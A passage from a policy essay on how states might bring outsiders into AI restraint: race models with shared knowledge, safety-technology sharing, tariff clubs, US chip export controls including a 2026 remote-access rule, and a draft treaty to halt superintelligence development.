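A laggard one discovery behind has a good chance of overtaking. When the laggard is three behind, the leader is so unlikely to be overtaken that it would rather keep the discovery and accept a race. The laggard then races because, even if it never wins, each round of research brings in knowledge worth about 3.4 on average, against losses of 1.25, including those from its own accidents.

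High stakes make this bargain easier to reach. If the loser's payoff fell by 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal however far behind it was, but the leader would never offer it, because defeat would do it too little harm. The gap has to be moderate only when coming first matters a great deal and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any bargain.

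The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop racing, but the leader would keep making discoveries and the gap would grow. Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was six discoveries behind. Starting from a gap of two, with a discovery every two and a half rounds, the leader would reach that point in about ten rounds and could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing again at a gap of five, while it still has a chance. The leader has no reason to pay a laggard that is about to race anyway, so it will stop paying at five. Foreseeing that, the laggard will race at four. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge holds the gap at two, so the laggard can still threaten to resume racing many rounds later, which gives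 the leader a reason to keep its word.

Cash fails in this way mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works. By the same logic, letting Chinese firms use American models over the internet would be more like giving cash than sharing knowledge, because the United States could cut off access at any time and China would not have learned how to build the models.

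The bargain can work without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret but may choose not to if the breakthrough is far away or accidents would do a lot of damage. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This deal can collapse if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to hand over, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

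The main objection is that shared knowledge may help the laggard build what it has promised not to build. The nuclear evidence is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite research in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and other research in which the prospect of help persuaded states to join the treaty. The problem is probably worse in AI, because ordinary and frontier research use much the same chips, people and methods, whereas a power station and a bomb are at least different objects. China also learns a good deal from published work without promising anything, so the United States would have to offer something better, which would be riskier to give away. The model also can't show whether a lead of six or seven months is in the right range, because nobody knows how many months one "discovery" represents.

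### Sharing safety methods alone

A state that leads in a technology can avoid part of this problem by sharing only what makes the technology safer. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines when nuclear powers help other states, including rivals, to guard their weapons. One of the main technologies for this is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them.

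In the 1990s, however, the United States declined a Chinese request for help with such locks. After the September 2001 attacks it spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, according to a 2007 New York Times report, but it did not provide the locks. American officials worried about revealing how their weapons worked, and Pakistani officials worried that an American device might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

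Ding's explanation is that complicated safety technology is harder to share than simple technology. A speech can convey the idea of a coded lock, but a modern lock is part of the warhead's design, so engineers from both countries would have to work together closely to pass on practical skills without giving away secrets. That requires trust, which usually takes years of contact to build. Such contact is now rarer between the United States and China. NTI (2026), a non-profit, reports that rivalry has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, ten years after the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. Experts from both sides still met there in July 2026.

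In AI, test methods and incident reports are fairly easy to share, and the two countries have agreed to exchange both. Details of how a company protects its models from theft are harder to share, because they would also show a thief where to look for gaps. Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into commercial products.

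A leading state can begin giving safety help without a treaty. The help is most useful where a state's accidents come from ignorance or poverty, as when a laboratory handles dangerous pathogens without proper training. But it does not oblige the recipient to hold back, and it can even encourage a state to use a dangerous technology sooner. In the race models, this happened when a hostile laggard's early versions became a little less risky.

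### Penalties on states that stay out

In the earlier example of ten identical states, a penalty of 2.5 on every outsider cancels what a member would gain by leaving, so an agreement among all ten is stable.

Someone has to impose the penalty, however. Suppose that each member does so separately, for example with a tariff, and that each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5. The total then depends on how many states have already joined:

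| Other states already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

A club of four never grows, because a fifth state does better outside. A state breaks even by joining a club of five and gains by joining a club of six or more. Each new member also increases the penalty for states still outside, so a club of six grows until all ten states are in. The same rules can therefore produce a club of four or a club of ten, depending on how many states start it. The founders can avoid the smaller club by agreeing that neither the limits nor the penalties take effect until seven states have signed.

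The economist William Nordhaus applied this idea to global warming in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one. In his model of 15 regions, no club lasted without penalties. Modest tariffs could hold a large club together at a moderate carbon price, but they worked much less well at $100 a ton, the highest price he tried, because the penalty has to be larger than what a country saves by staying out. Small tariffs are also a believable threat in his model, because a large importer can gain from them when foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business.

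That advantage disappears if the outsider retaliates, which is the main difficulty in AI. The 24 countries that signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call are in the position of the club of four, because they would have to penalise the United States, which designs most of their AI chips and defends many of these countries. The United States and China together could put heavy pressure on almost everyone else, so penalties would become far more useful once those two had agreed on something. Penalties do little to bring in a state that stays out for lack of means, such as Haiti, because a tariff would leave it with even less money for inspectors.

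### Denying outsiders the chips

Other states can deny an outsider technology without its agreement. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. That rule had a gap in practice. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had to issue guidance in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies were obtaining chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. A Chinese company could also rent time on chips owned by others.

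The department filed a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it covers linked data centres as well as single sites. A company could apparently still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

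The rule can cover chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago if the centre later takes on Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. If a centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume the rule applies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for the chips themselves because the Commerce Department thinks they might pass them on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that other countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

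Some of those states had just joined the American supply group. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the day before the department filed the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chips going to the Emirates now need a licence, with an exception for approved companies. It also predicts immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers not already approved. Membership therefore protects a country less than it might have hoped.

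Within a year, the United States made it easier for Chinese companies to buy good chips and harder for them to rent them. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes how President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The November rule limits who can use the machines, but it also removed a control, never enforced, on exporting the trained parameters of AI models, so anyone is free to download a model that those machines have produced.

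### Does denial buy time or make an enemy?

Export controls have clearly made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Within a year, DeepSeek still released its R1 model. It had trained the model R1 was built on using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American controls.

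China's lag has changed little since then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), put the American lead at around six months, and ChinaTalk's estimate a year later was much the same. The gap Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models also widened only slightly. This suggests that the controls have helped to preserve a lead of months but have not extended it to years. It does not show that they failed, because China might have caught up or gone ahead with unlimited chips.

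Denial could still make the laggard more dangerous by making it more hostile. In the simplified race described earlier, the level of enmity at which a laggard gambled rose from 0.4 to 0.67 when its attempt became more likely to fizzle. If a chip shortage raised the threshold by the same amount, a laggard whose enmity rose from 0.35 to 0.6 because of the controls would still wait, but one whose enmity rose to 0.7 would gamble. Since nobody can measure enmity, the best available evidence is how China behaves. So far it has kept talking, and Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen went ahead on the day the new rule took effect. That is reassuring about the short term, but it is little guide to what China would do if it came to believe that it could never catch up.

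The controls also don't reward restraint. The restricted countries are mostly those under an American arms embargo, so China could not get off the list by accepting limits on its AI. When the United States relaxed its policy on the H200, it asked for a share of the revenue, though it could have asked for inspections. A government that hopes to trade chips for restraint later has to keep something to offer and avoid pushing the laggard so far back that, as in Stafford and Trager's model, it no longer sees any reason to make a deal.

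### A draft treaty and the states that never agreed to it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter combination of these instruments. Their treaty would stop superintelligence development, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval. Members would also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored buildings. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level. At that rate, the 750 that the American rule lets a Chinese customer rent at one site would reach it in about 16 days.

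The treaty starts with the United States and China, which form a council where each has a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want every state to take part. The draft treats states outside it as follows:

- Members refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, except in special cases. Sales of chips between members normally go ahead.
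- Companies in those states can still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though the commentary suggests that members could ban this too.
- If a state works towards superintelligence anyway, members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can go on to disrupt the project.

The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The commentary lists being able to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a benefit of membership, so one reason to join is to avoid becoming the target of such a response.

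Denying outsiders hardware would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today would fit on one chip in about two and a half years. The draft therefore bans members from doing some kinds of research. An outsider that kept publishing better methods could undermine the limits without owning many chips, and members could do little to stop it short of coercion.

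The legal objection to these measures is that a treaty does not bind states that have not accepted it (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 34). Members may still refuse to sell chips to those states, since no state is generally entitled to buy them. They have less freedom to bomb or sabotage a data centre, because the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. The council condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. It can also impose duties on every state, as it did in 2004 when it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The United States and China could ask it to impose similar duties for superintelligence, but Russia, France or Britain could veto the resolution.

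The draft also raises a question of fairness. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every monitored training run in every member country, and the two governments would decide who else could sit on the council. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the computing that the ban would permit. A country such as India or Brazil could therefore face sanctions for training a model weaker than ones its citizens can already download. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and that a limit set too high could not be corrected afterwards.

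Scher and colleagues' best answer to the complaint about consent is that the risk is an externality, because people everywhere could be killed by something they have not consented to either. This is persuasive if the danger is as great as they believe. They take a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as sufficient reason to act, but governments that put the chance far lower would see the treaty as two powerful countries forbidding everyone else from competing. Force would also work least well on the outsiders that matter most. Members could threaten Laos safely, but Laos has no frontier project to stop. A raid on a Russian data centre could start a nuclear war.

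Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty, and they suggest starting with transparency measures. Their proposal for Taiwan could be useful much sooner. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for chip factories would bring in the most important excluded government without settling whether Taiwan is a country.

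### Matching the instrument to the outsider

| Outsider | Most suitable instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing leader, such as the United States in AI | Penalties, but only from a club with several large economies | It can retaliate, and its allies depend on it |
| Capable laggard that fears losing, such as China in AI | Shared technology in return for restraint | The knowledge may help it reach the breakthrough |
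| Free-rider that depends on trade | Penalties | A small club cannot make them heavy enough |
| State without money or specialists, such as Haiti | Shared safety methods, with training and funds | Help does not guarantee that it keeps any limits |
| Excluded state, such as Taiwan | Inspection under a separate arrangement | Other members may object |
| Closed and hostile laggard, such as North Korea | Denial of equipment | Smuggling, theft and downloaded models |
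| Host of other countries' data centres, such as Malaysia | Help with checking customers, backed by penalties | It loses business if other hosts are less strict |
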